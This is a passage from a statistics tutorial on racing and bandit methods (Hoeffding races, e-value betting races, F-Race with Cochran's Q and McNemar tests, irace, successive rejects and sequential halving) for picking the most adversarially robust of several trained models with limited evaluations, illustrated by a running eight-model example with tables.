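and $c$ is a constant greater than 4. The $t^2$ takes the place of $n$. It gives later rounds a smaller and smaller share of the permitted error, and because the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, the total stays within $\Delta$ however long the race runs. With probability at least $1-\Delta$, successive elimination finds the single best candidate after a number of evaluations of order

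$$\sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \frac{\log\big(m/(\Delta g_i)\big)}{g_i^2},$$

where $g_i$ is candidate $i$'s gap.

Their interval is wider than their proof requires, since a denominator of $2t$ instead of $t$, with $c = \pi^2/3$, still satisfies the union bound. Even with the narrower interval, H would need 213 inputs, G 407 and F 1,005, so the Hoeffding race is better with only 1,000 inputs. Successive elimination can continue past 1,000, but separating A from B would take about 150,000 inputs. Jamieson and Nowak's *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting* describes intervals in which $\log\log t$ replaces $\log t^2$. These help mainly in very long races.

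Elimination procedures test all survivors equally often. A procedure called LUCB instead tests only two candidates at each step: the current leader and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit. In simulations with six options, Jamieson and Nowak found that LUCB concentrated on the best one early, while elimination barely distinguished it from the others until late in the run. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan also found evidence favouring this kind of adaptive sampling over racing. The advantage is less clear for robustness tests, because LUCB tests candidates on different numbers of inputs and so loses some of the benefit of paired comparison. It also chooses what to test next after every pair of evaluations, which makes it hard to run attacks in large batches.

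### Confidence sequences and e-values

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a number of inputs chosen beforehand. A tester who keeps looking at the interval and stops when it gives a clear answer will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence fixes this. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, define it as a series of sets $C_t$ that all contain the true value $\theta$ at once with the stated probability:

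$$\Pr\big(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With a confidence sequence, the tester may check the results at any time and stop for any reason, including running out of GPU budget. The Hoeffding race's intervals already form a crude confidence sequence, but splitting the allowed error probability among the checks makes them wider. Newer constructions avoid most of this widening by using the fact that a candidate's average after 101 inputs is nearly the same as after 100.

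Many of them rely on e-values. ERCIM News' *E-values* (2026), a special issue on the subject, defines an e-value as a nonnegative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One way to build an e-value is by betting. Suppose the hypothesis is that H is at least as robust as A. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis on each new input, with a stake of 0.3:

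- If A withstands the input and H fails, the capital is multiplied by 1.3.
- If H withstands it and A fails, the capital is multiplied by 0.7.
- If both withstand it or both fail, the capital stays the same.

If H is at least as robust as A, the capital has no tendency to grow, and its expected value never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches $K$ is then at most $1/K$. A large capital is therefore evidence that H is less robust than A, no matter when the tester checks.

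A race runs one such bet for each candidate against each rival, and a candidate drops out when the capital from any bet against it reaches $(m-1)/\Delta$, here $7/0.05 = 140$. Only seven bets could eliminate the best candidate, one for each rival, so the chance of losing it is at most $7/140 = 0.05$. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

If the models' results are independent, A withstands and H fails on 49% of inputs, and the reverse happens on 9%. A's capital against H then reaches 140 after 52 inputs and H drops out, whereas the Hoeffding race needs 159 inputs to drop H. G drops out after 74 inputs, F after 129, E after 208 and D after 534. The race leaves A, B and C and uses about 4,000 evaluations, half as many as an exhaustive comparison. Part of the saving comes from not having to correct for each look at the data. The rest comes from testing the difference between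 two models directly instead of waiting for their separate intervals to move apart.

The tester must choose each stake before seeing the result it applies to. A stake of 0.3 is too high for close rivals: A's capital against C would shrink, although A is better. With a stake of 0.1, it would grow, but too slowly to reach 140 within 1,000 inputs. A tester who doesn't know the gaps can run several stakes and average the capitals, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. ERCIM News also warns that e-values may need more data than a classical test whose sample size was fixed in advance. In a race, the tester has to check the results repeatedly, so a fixed-sample test is rarely the relevant comparison.

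### A guarantee about the test set or about the population

"The best candidate" can mean the one with the highest score on these 1,000 inputs or the one with the highest score over the whole population of inputs. The plain Hoeffding race works for either meaning. If the test set is a random sample and the race takes it in random order, the first $t$ inputs are also a random sample from the population. With respect to the test set, the race draws without replacement, since it never uses an input twice. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality still holds in that case, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recounts.

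A tester who only needs to know about the test set can do better, because each evaluation leaves fewer unknown results. After 900 of 1,000 inputs, only the last 100 can still change a candidate's score. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive a Hoeffding-type interval that takes this into account. With the same union bound as before, its half-width is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2nm/\Delta)}\;\frac{\sqrt{t}}{t + A_t}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{i-1}{n-i+1}.$$

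Without $A_t$, this is the ordinary half-width. The centre of the interval also changes, from the plain average to a weighted one. $A_t$ has little effect early in a race and a large effect near the end. Halfway through the test set, it makes the interval 28% narrower.

They also give a confidence sequence for 0/1 results. It starts from a distribution over the possible totals, such as a uniform one, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each result. It excludes any total whose probability has fallen to $\alpha$ times its starting value or less. The guarantee holds even if the starting distribution is badly wrong, though the intervals are then wider. In one of their examples, 650 of 1,000 items are successes, and the sequence rules out every total up to 550 after 260 items. In a robustness test, this means that if a candidate's score on the full test set is 0.65, a tester could conclude after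 260 inputs that it is above 0.55.

The table applies the main rules to the running example, assuming the observed rates equal the true rates. The figures for the 0/1 confidence sequence are approximate.

| Rule | H out | G out | F out | E out | D out | C out | Evaluations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, checked every input | 159 | 282 | 634 | – | – | – | 6,075 | either |
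| Hoeffding, checked every 50 | 150 | 200 | 450 | 800 | – | – | 5,600 | either |
| Betting, stake 0.3 | 52 | 74 | 129 | 208 | 534 | – | 3,997 | population |
| Hoeffding, without replacement | 138 | 221 | 394 | 543 | 749 | 923 | 4,968 | test set |
| 0/1 confidence sequence, without replacement | 80 | 140 | 270 | 400 | 610 | 820 | 4,300 | test set |

The last rule would even drop B, after about 980 inputs. But B will sometimes outscore A on 1,000 inputs by chance, and a race with a test-set guarantee will then return B, which is correct for the test set even though B is the less robust model. A test-set guarantee is enough to reproduce a benchmark ranking or to match the choice exhaustive evaluation would have made. For deployment, the tester should want the population guarantee and accept that A and B remain tied.

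The betting race can also target the test set, but the bets need adjusting. After a run of inputs that favoured A, the remaining inputs must favour H for the two totals to be equal, and a fair bet has to account for that. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a general conversion that, at each step, replaces the hypothesised average over the whole set with the average the untested items would need for the hypothesis to hold. The same conversion works for any confidence sequence for bounded results.

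These guarantees assume a random order and cover only sampling error. If an attack misses more adversarial examples on one model than on another, a narrow interval will surround the wrong value.

### Stopping at a near-best model

A race can use much of its computation to separate candidates whose difference hardly matters. A tester who would accept a regret of up to $\tau$ can stop as soon as no rival's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by more than $\tau$. If the intervals contain the true values, the leader is then within $\tau$ of the best. Suppose the tester has 10,000 inputs for the eight candidates and sets $\tau = 0.05$. The Hoeffding race can stop after about 6,100 inputs and select A, although separating A from B would take about 75,000. Even-Dar and colleagues add a similar rule to successive elimination, so that it stops once the surviving candidates have had enough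 tests for the chosen tolerance.

With 1,000 inputs, the promise is weaker than many testers would expect. The half-width at the end of the Hoeffding race is 0.08, which guarantees only that the leader is within 0.16 of the best. A tester who gives up racing and looks at the scores once can promise more. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, give the number of inputs this takes per candidate:

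$$t = \frac{2}{\tau^2}\log\frac{m}{\Delta}.$$

For $\tau = 0.10$ that is 1,015 inputs, almost exactly the test set in the example. For $\tau = 0.05$ it is about 4,060.

Even-Dar and colleagues also propose median elimination, which drops the worse half of the candidates in each round and removes the factor $\log m$ from the total number of samples. In theory, this makes it optimal up to a constant for large fields. But the constant is so large that Hassidim and colleagues find the single-look method needs fewer samples for any field of fewer than $2^{1500}$ candidates. Jamieson and Nowak likewise found in simulations that a procedure built on median elimination barely beat uniform sampling. Median elimination is therefore a poor choice for selecting among a few dozen robust models.

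Some testers want a shortlist instead of one winner, so they can choose by speed or memory use. Mason, Jain and colleagues study how to return every option within a chosen distance of the best in *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020). They argue that this is more natural than asking for a fixed number of options, since the number of good ones varies. In one *New Yorker* caption contest, 27 captions had ratings within 20% of the best, and in another, 748 did.

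Finding a shortlist can be harder than finding a winner. The tester must place each candidate above or below a line set a fixed tolerance below the best score, and the number of inputs this takes grows with the inverse square of the candidate's distance from the line. With a tolerance of 0.05 in the running example, the line is at 0.65 and C, at 0.64, is only 0.01 below it. Placing C correctly would take roughly four times as many inputs as separating A from B. Mason and colleagues therefore require the list to include every candidate within the tolerance but allow it to include others slightly outside. With a slack of 0.02, the tester could leave C on the list and stop much sooner.

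## Dropping models by rank tests with F-Race

The Hoeffding race puts a separate interval around each candidate's score, so it doesn't use the fact that a run of hard inputs lowers A's and C's scores together but hardly changes the difference between them. *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, 2002) introduced F-Race, which compares the candidates within each input so that differences in difficulty cancel. F-Race usually needs far fewer inputs than a Hoeffding race, but it doesn't limit the error probability of the race as a whole.

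### Comparing candidates on the same inputs

In a paired comparison of A and C, each input gives a difference of 1 if only A withstands it, −1 if only C does, and 0 if they agree. Let $b$ be the share of inputs that only A withstands and $c$ the share that only C withstands. The average difference is then $b - c$, and its variance per input is

$$b + c - (b-c)^2.$$

Suppose that in the running example A and C both withstand 61% of inputs, neither withstands 27%, only A withstands 9% and only C withstands 3%. These shares match their robust accuracies of 0.70 and 0.64. When both models are tested on the same inputs, the difference between their results on an input has variance 0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06² = 0.116. With separate inputs for each model, the variance would be 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.440. By the two-standard-error standard, using the same inputs cuts the number needed to tell A from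 C from 490 to 130.

The next table extends the example by assuming that each rival withstands 3% of inputs that A does not:

| Rival | Only A withstands | Only the rival withstands | Inputs needed, independent results | Inputs needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5% | 3% | 4,276 | 796 |
| C | 9% | 3% | 490 | 130 |
| D | 13% | 3% | 180 | 60 |
| E | 18% | 3% | 82 | 34 |
| F | 23% | 3% | 46 | 22 |
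| G | 33% | 3% | 20 | 12 |
| H | 43% | 3% | 11 | 8 |

Pairing helps most when comparing models of similar robustness. It hardly matters for H, but it makes a 1,000-input test set large enough to compare A and B. The gain in a real race depends on how often the models fail on the same inputs, which the tester can estimate from the first hundred or so. If A and C failed independently, $b$ and $c$ would be 25.2% and 19.2%, and pairing would gain nothing.

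If a run crashes on one candidate, the tester should repeat the run or drop that input for all candidates, so that the comparison stays paired.

### The F-Race procedure

Birattari and colleagues wanted to choose settings for metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods for problems too large to solve exactly. With trained models in place of settings, their procedure works as follows:

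1. Test every survivor on a new random input.
2. Rank the survivors on that input from worst to best. Tied candidates share the average of the ranks they occupy.
3. Use the Friedman test to check whether the rankings so far show any difference among the survivors. If they don't, keep everyone and return to step 1.
4. If they do, compare the leader with each other survivor and drop those that are significantly worse.
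5. Rank the remaining candidates afresh on all the inputs so far, and continue until one is left or the budget runs out.

Let $s$ be the number of survivors, $t$ the number of inputs so far, $R_{lj}$ the rank of candidate $j$ on input $l$, and $R_j$ the sum of that candidate's ranks. The Friedman statistic is

$$T = \frac{(s-1)\sum_j \big(R_j - \tfrac{t(s+1)}{2}\big)^2}{V}, \qquad V = \sum_l\sum_j R_{lj}^2 - \frac{t\,s\,(s+1)^2}{4}.$$

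If the candidates were all equally good, each rank sum would be close to $t(s+1)/2$. The numerator measures how far the sums are from that value, and $V$ measures how much the individual ranks vary. Under the null hypothesis that every ranking of the candidates is equally likely on each input, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $s-1$ degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the test rejects this hypothesis when $T$ exceeds 5.99 for three survivors or 14.07 for eight.

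In step 4, the race drops candidate $j$ if its rank sum is below that of the leader $h$ and

$$\frac{|R_j - R_h|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{2t\,\big(1 - \frac{T}{t(s-1)}\big)\,V}{(t-1)(s-1)}}}$$

exceeds a critical value from Student's t distribution, which is about 2 unless there are very few inputs. The fraction $T/(t(s-1))$ is known as Kendall's $W$. It runs from 0, when the inputs show no consistent order among the candidates, to 1, when every input ranks them the same way. A higher $W$ makes the denominator smaller, so a smaller difference is enough to drop a candidate.

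### Cochran's Q and McNemar's test for yes/no results

A robustness evaluation has only two outcomes, so most of the ranks are ties. On any input where the candidates disagree, the ones that withstand it rank exactly $s/2$ places above the ones that fail. Ranking therefore loses no information, and the Friedman statistic simplifies to Cochran's Q:

$$Q = \frac{s(s-1)\sum_j (G_j - \bar G)^2}{\sum_l u_l\,(s-u_l)}.$$

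Here $G_j$ is the number of inputs that candidate $j$ has withstood, $\bar G$ is the average of the $G_j$, and $u_l$ is the number of survivors that withstood input $l$. Inputs that all survivors withstand, or all fail, add nothing to either sum.

Suppose A, C and G are the survivors after 12 inputs, with these results:

| Inputs | A | C | G | Ranks of A, C, G | $u$ | $u(3-u)$ for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
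| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 4 | 27, 25.5, 19.5 | | 10 |

The average total is 7, so $Q = 3 \times 2 \times (2^2 + 1^2 + 3^2)/10 = 8.4$. The Friedman formula gives the same value from the rank sums. Since 8.4 exceeds 5.99, the tester compares the others with A. The denominator in step 4 is 2.31, which gives 7.5/2.31 = 3.25 for G and 1.5/2.31 = 0.65 for C. The critical value is 2.07, so the tester drops G and keeps C.

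The evidence against G is weaker than it looks, because it consists of only five inputs that A withstood and G did not. If the two were equally robust, five disagreements would all favor the same model one time in 16, or about 6%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The formula in step 4 gives a probability of about 0.4% because it estimates one standard error for all the pairs together, and A and C agree so often that this estimate is too small for A and G. A careful tester can compare each rival with the leader separately.

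McNemar's test does this, and it is also what Cochran's Q becomes when only two survivors remain. If A alone withstands $n_A$ inputs and C alone withstands $n_C$, the statistic is

$$M = \frac{(n_A - n_C)^2}{n_A + n_C},$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when $M$ exceeds 3.84. After 200 inputs at the rates assumed above, A alone would have withstood 18 inputs and C alone 6, so $M = 144/24 = 6$ and C would drop out.

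König adapted F-Race to neural networks by using Cochran's Q test when three or more networks remained and McNemar's test when two remained. If the result was significant, Dunn's pairwise test followed at the 5% level. This version dropped networks more slowly than a race without a statistical test.

Ranking is riskier when the scores are the sizes of the smallest successful perturbations. Suppose model X fails at 9/255 on every input, while Y fails at 12/255 on 60% of inputs and at 2/255 on the rest. Y ranks higher on most inputs, so F-Race would favour it. But X has a robust accuracy of 100% against an adversary limited to 8/255, while Y has only 60%. A tester who knows the adversary's limit should convert the perturbation sizes to 0/1 results before ranking.

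### The original experiment

Birattari and colleagues tested F-Race on an ant colony algorithm, which looks for short routes by imitating how ants lay trails. The task was to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem. They tried four values for each of four settings, which gave 256 configurations, and generated 400 problem instances of 300 to 500 cities each. In a robustness race, the configurations would be the candidate models and the instances would be the inputs.

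They first ran every configuration on every instance for ten seconds, which took about 12 days of computation, and stored the results. They could then simulate any number of races by looking up the results. In each of 1,000 trials, they shuffled the instances and gave each racing method a budget of 5 × 256 = 1,280 runs, enough for exhaustive evaluation to test each configuration on only five instances. They tested each winner on ten instances that the race had not used.

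They compared F-Race with two races based on the paired t-test, which compares average costs instead of ranks. One race used the test as it stands. The other applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of comparisons. The averages at the end of the budget were:

| Race | Survivors | Instances each survivor had faced |
|---|---|---|
| F-Race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
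| t-test, uncorrected | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| t-test, Bonferroni | 253.8 | 5 |

F-Race's winners were significantly better on the unseen instances than those of either rival. By dropping weak configurations early, F-Race could test the good ones on many more instances. Birattari and colleagues also compared it with an exhaustive evaluation that used as many instances as F-Race had reached in each trial. The exhaustive evaluation took about 19,950 runs, or 55 hours, per trial, compared with 3.5 hours for F-Race, and they found no significant difference in the quality of the winners.

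The experiment covers only one algorithm and one kind of problem, and all 1,000 trials reuse the same 400 instances. Birattari and colleagues do not claim that F-Race is generally superior. Route lengths also contain more information than robustness results do. Two configurations nearly always find routes of different lengths, so almost every instance helps to rank them, while A and B disagree on only 8% of inputs.

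### The problem of repeated testing

F-Race tests at the 5% level after every input, but this does not hold the error probability of the whole race to 5%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows how quickly the risk of error grows when researchers repeatedly compare two equally effective treatments:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Probability of at least one significant difference |
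|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited testing, a false difference is certain to appear eventually.

In a robustness race between two candidates, McNemar's statistic changes only when they disagree. If two equally robust candidates disagree on about 80 of 1,000 inputs, Pocock's figures suggest that the race would drop one of them about a third of the time. This mistake causes no regret, because the candidates are equally good.

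Losing the best candidate to a worse one is less likely. In a two-candidate race against A, with McNemar's test after every input and the rates assumed above, B would eliminate A about 2.6% of the time and C only 0.4%. But the risk grows with the number of close rivals. Twenty candidates like B could together raise it to as much as 50%, depending on how much their results overlap, although the regret would still be only 0.02.

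The overall test in step 3 protects against false eliminations only when all the survivors are equally good. If H is still in the race, the test will soon be significant because of H, and the race will then compare A with B at the plain 5% level.

Those who use F-Race for tuning mostly accept the extra risk, because the race with the Bonferroni correction dropped only about two of its 256 configurations. The user guide for irace, a package that grew out of F-Race, recommends against such corrections because they typically make the test too strict and the search stagnates. Pérez Cáceres, López-Ibáñez and Stützle, in *An Analysis of Parameters of irace* (2014), tried stricter and looser tests on three tuning problems. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% clearly harmed the results on one problem and made no significant difference on another. On the third, it slightly improved the results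 with the rank test and made no significant difference with the t-test.

There are three reasons to give this evidence less weight for robustness races. First, the Bonferroni race ran out of budget after about five instances. Even if its correction covered only the 255 comparisons with the leader, a t-test on five results would need a statistic of about 13 to reach significance, compared with 2.8 without the correction. Five results are too few to show much with any method. Second, the corrected race used the t-test, so the experiment doesn't show how a corrected F-Race would have performed. Third, irace can generate new configurations similar to one it has wrongly dropped, but a team choosing among trained networks loses a dropped network for good.

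With several hundred inputs, a correction is affordable. Pocock gives the stricter level that each test must meet to keep the overall error at 5%, provided the tester fixes the number of tests in advance:

| Number of tests | Level for each test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94% |
| 5 | 1.58% |
| 10 | 1.06% |
| 20 | 0.75% |

In the running example, a tester who compares the candidates after every 50 inputs makes at most 20 tests. Dividing 0.75% by the seven rivals gives about 0.11% per comparison, and McNemar's statistic must then exceed 10.7 instead of 3.84. If the observed rates equal the assumed ones, the two races go as follows:

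| McNemar's test every 50 inputs | E to H out | D out | C out | B out | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 5% level | 50 | 100 | 150 | 800 | 2,050 |
| Corrected, 0.11% level | 50 to 100 | 200 | 400 | – | 2,900 |

The corrected race still saves 64% of the 8,000 evaluations, compared with 74% without the correction. It ends with A and B tied, whereas the uncorrected race selects A. The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates. If 98 models started the race, C would drop out after 550 inputs instead of 400.

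Uncorrected F-Race therefore makes sense for a quick search where a slightly worse winner is acceptable. A team that has to defend its choice should use the corrected test or a confidence sequence, which doesn't require a fixed number of tests. On these paired results, the betting race with a stake of 0.3 would use about 2,950 evaluations, almost the same as the corrected race.

### When to run the first test

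A race is most likely to drop a good candidate near the start, when a few unlucky results can decide a comparison. Balaprakash, Birattari and Stützle (2007), in *Improvement Strategies for the F-Race algorithm*, wait for five instances before the first Friedman test, and irace does the same by default. Pérez Cáceres and colleagues compared this with testing after two instances. Testing earlier gave significantly worse results on one of their three problems and made no clear difference on the other two.

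Five inputs are too few for 0/1 results. A and B disagree about once in every 12 or 13 inputs, so after five inputs the tester has usually learned nothing about which is better. The approximation behind McNemar's test is also poor for small counts. Four disagreements that all favour B give $M = 4$, enough to drop A at the 5% level, but four disagreements between equally robust candidates all favour the same one one time in eight.

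In the race between A and B, these four-in-a-row eliminations account for 2.0 of the 2.6 percentage points of risk. Waiting for at least six disagreements before testing a pair lowers the total to about 1.1%. Six is also the smallest number that can reach the 5% level in an exact test, since six results all go the same way by chance one time in 32. A and C would need about 50 inputs to reach six disagreements, and A and B about 75, so a first test after 50 to 100 inputs is reasonable.

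The early inputs should also be representative. If the first 50 photographs were mostly ships and lorries, a model that is weak on animals could take the lead. irace lets the user group instances into blocks, each with one instance from every class, and eliminates candidates only after a complete block. By default, the first test then comes after five blocks instead of five instances, which is 50 inputs for CIFAR-10's ten classes.

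### Generating new candidates with irace

F-Race chooses from a fixed list of candidates. If a team can easily produce new ones, it can use iterated racing, which alternates between racing candidates and generating new ones similar to the winners. Balaprakash and colleagues draw the first candidates at random from the whole range of settings and race them. They then centre a normal distribution on each survivor's settings and draw new candidates from these distributions, using those of the better survivors more often. The survivors race again alongside the new candidates. Each round narrows the distributions, so the search concentrates on the most promising settings.

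irace automates this process. It plans $\lfloor 2 + \log_2 d \rfloor$ rounds for $d$ settings and divides the budget among them. In one of the problems that Pérez Cáceres and colleagues studied, with 11 settings and a budget of 5,000 runs, this means five rounds, the first with 1,000 runs shared by 166 candidates. Later rounds have fewer candidates and test them on more instances, because the candidates become more alike and harder to tell apart. On two of the three problems, a single race among random candidates did significantly worse than the full procedure. On the third, it did about as well.

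irace also protects earlier winners. A new candidate may do well on two or three instances by luck, so irace doesn't drop a previous winner until the newcomers have faced all the instances that the winner has. The winner's earlier results stay on record and don't need to be computed again, which matters when each result takes minutes of verification.

The main obstacle to using iterated racing for robustness is training time, because each new candidate is a new model and few teams could adversarially train 166 large networks for a first round. Iterated racing is more practical for models that train quickly, such as small decision trees, or for a defence whose settings can change without retraining the network. Since irace looks for the lowest score, a tester could give it batches of 50 inputs as instances and return the share of each batch on which the candidate fails.

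The two statistical tests in irace suit different aims. When Pérez Cáceres and colleagues tuned a program for solving logic problems, the rank test led to settings that were faster on most problems, while the t-test led to settings that did much better on one group of problems, because it accounts for the size of differences. The t-test fits batches of robustness results better, since robust accuracy is an average over all inputs.

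A search that tries hundreds of candidates on the same inputs will also favour settings that happen to suit those inputs. The irace guide therefore advises users who tune machine-learning models to set aside part of the data, typically 30%, and test the final choice on it.

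## Dividing a fixed budget into elimination rounds

The races described so far may end with several candidates left, so a team with a fixed budget may prefer to decide beforehand how many candidates to drop and when. Successive rejects and sequential halving both drop the lowest scorers on a fixed schedule, whether or not the differences are significant, and always end with one candidate. Both methods come from bandit theory, and their designers did not test them on adversarial robustness. In this section, the running example has a budget of 4,000 evaluations, half of what exhaustive evaluation takes.

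### Successive rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos introduced successive rejects, which drops one candidate at the end of each phase, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010). Let $m$ be the number of candidates, $N$ the budget in evaluations, and $n_k$ the number of inputs each survivor has been evaluated on by the end of phase $k$.

```
L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m)
for k = 1 to m-1:
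    n_k = (N - m) / (L * (m + 1 - k)), rounded up
    test each survivor on new inputs until it has n_k results
    drop the survivor with the lowest average over its n_k results
return the last survivor
```

The constant $L$ keeps the total within the budget. For eight candidates it is 2.218, which gives this timetable:

| Phase | Candidates tested | Inputs faced by the end | Expected to drop out |
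|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 225 | H |
| 2 | 7 | 258 | G |
| 3 | 6 | 300 | F |
| 4 | 5 | 360 | E |
| 5 | 4 | 450 | D |
| 6 | 3 | 600 | C |
| 7 | 2 | 900 | B |

The total is 3,993 evaluations. The tester keeps all earlier results, so the second phase needs only 33 new inputs.

The timetable does not depend on how far behind a candidate is. H stays in for 225 inputs, although the betting race described earlier could drop it after 52. Audibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A tester can add one of the earlier elimination rules and give the saved evaluations to the survivors, but this adds a small chance of error.

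The number of inputs also limits how much budget the method can use. The last two candidates are each tested on about $N/(2L)$ inputs, so with eight candidates a test set of 1,000 runs out at a budget of about 4,440 evaluations. With the 98 candidates that Bunzel counted in the CIFAR-10 ranking, it runs out at about 9,400, a tenth of the evaluations needed for exhaustive testing, and the first model is eliminated after 21 inputs. A team with more computation than that should lengthen the early phases, because the standard timetable eliminates models after the fewest inputs there.

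### Two measures of hardness

The error bound for successive rejects depends on how closely the rivals crowd the best candidate. Let $g_{(i)}$ be the gap of the $i$-th best candidate, and give the best candidate the same gap as the runner-up. Audibert and colleagues define two measures (neither has anything to do with candidate H):

$$H_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{g_{(i)}^2}, \qquad H_2 = \max_i \frac{i}{g_{(i)}^2}.$$

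Telling a candidate from the best takes a number of tests proportional to $1/g^2$, and $H_1$ is the sum of these numbers. $H_2$ is the largest value of $i/g_{(i)}^2$ over all $i$, because $i$ candidates have gaps no larger than $g_{(i)}$ and each may need about $1/g_{(i)}^2$ tests. The two differ by at most a logarithmic factor, since $H_2 \le H_1 \le \log(2m)\,H_2$.

In the running example, $H_1$ is 5,465 and $H_2$ is $2/0.02^2 = 5{,}000$. The value of $H_2$ comes from B alone, and the next largest term, from C, is only 833.

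The probability that successive rejects returns the wrong candidate is at most

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{N-m}{L\,H_2}\right).$$

The proof is short. During phase $k$, only $k-1$ candidates have dropped out, so at least one of the $k$ worst is still in the race. If the best candidate drops out at the end of that phase, its average must be no higher than that of this weak survivor. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rival with gap $g$ catches up with the best candidate after $n_k$ inputs with probability at most $e^{-n_k g^2}$. Each of the $k$ worst has a gap of at least $g_{(m+1-k)}$, so the total probability of error is at most

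$$\sum_{k=1}^{m-1} k\,\exp\!\big(-n_k\,g_{(m+1-k)}^2\big).$$

The timetable makes $n_k$ proportional to $1/(m+1-k)$, so $n_k\,g_{(m+1-k)}^2$ is at least $(N-m)/(L H_2)$ in every phase. Replacing each exponent by this value and adding up the factors $k$ gives the bound.

### What the guarantee is worth with 1,000 inputs

With 4,000 evaluations, the bound on the probability of error is 19.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound falls below 5% only at about 70,000 evaluations, when the last two candidates would each be tested on some 15,800 inputs. The whole grid has only 8,000 cells. Even without B, getting the bound below 5% would take about 7,000 evaluations, which is enough to test the other seven candidates on every input.

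The actual error can be much lower than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes that every weak candidate is as close to A as the closest one. Keeping each candidate's own gap in the sum lowers the requirement from 70,000 evaluations to about 33,000. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose. After 900 inputs, it gives an upper bound of 70% on the chance that B's score has matched or passed A's. The true chance would be about 18% if the two models' results were independent, and 1.6% with the paired results assumed for F-Race, where A and B disagree on 8% of inputs.

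Pairing also weakens the formal guarantee. The proof assumes that candidates' results are independent. When candidates share inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives only half the exponent, because the bound must also hold for models that fail on opposite inputs. Sharing inputs should still help in practice.

Audibert and colleagues ran seven simulations with 0/1 results and budgets close to $H_1$. In one, the best of 20 options succeeded half the time and the others 40% of the time, with a budget of 2,000 tests. The bound on successive rejects' probability of choosing the wrong option is about 138 in that case, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet successive rejects did substantially better than equal testing and a Hoeffding race in all seven simulations. The running example's budget of 4,000 evaluations is somewhat below its $H_1$, so it is slightly harder than these simulations.

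Mistakes in the example would also do little harm. Nearly all of them would be choosing B, so the expected regret is about 0.016 × 0.02, or 0.0003. The team gets no warning that the result was close, so it has to check the final scores itself.

### Sequential halving

With 98 candidates, successive rejects has 97 separate elimination points, which makes large batches awkward. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed dropping half the field at a time, so that 98 candidates need only seven rounds:

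```
R = log2(m), rounded up
for each of R rounds:
    t = N / (R * number of survivors), rounded down
    test each survivor on t new inputs
    keep the better half, judged on this round's t results
return the last survivor
```

Every round gets an equal share of the budget. In the example, the first round tests eight models on 166 inputs, the second tests four on 333, and the third tests two on 666, for a total of 3,992 evaluations. The first cut should remove models E to H, and the second should remove C and D.

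Stephens (2022), in *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the error bound with its proof:

$$3\log_2 m\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{N}{8\,H_2\log_2 m}\right).$$

The best candidate is eliminated only if it scores in the lower half of a round, which requires at least a third of the candidates outside the true top quarter to score as high as it does. The proof bounds the expected number that do, then uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability that a third do. In the running example, this bound falls below 5% only at about 620,000 evaluations. That is nearly nine times the figure for successive rejects, but most of the difference comes from looser constants in the proof, so it is a poor reason to prefer one method to the other.

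The published method ranks candidates in each round using only new inputs, so the two finalists would need 166 + 333 + 666 = 1,165 different inputs, but the test set has 1,000. Discarding the earlier results also wastes data. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) describes a variant that ranks candidates on all their observations so far, and *Box Thirding* (2026) states the algorithm without fixing the number of tests per round.

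Both changes suit the running example. If the tester keeps all results and cuts the field after 250, 500 and 1,000 inputs per model, the rounds take 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 evaluations, which uses the budget exactly. The next table compares the schedules, under the paired rates assumed earlier, by the chance that B beats A in their last comparison. That outcome accounts for nearly all of the error.

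| Schedule | Evaluations | Inputs in the last comparison | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing of all eight | 4,000 | 500 | 5.6% |
| Sequential halving as published | 3,992 | 666 | 3.3% |
| Successive rejects | 3,993 | 900 | 1.6% |
| Halving with stored results | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Exhaustive evaluation | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1.2% |

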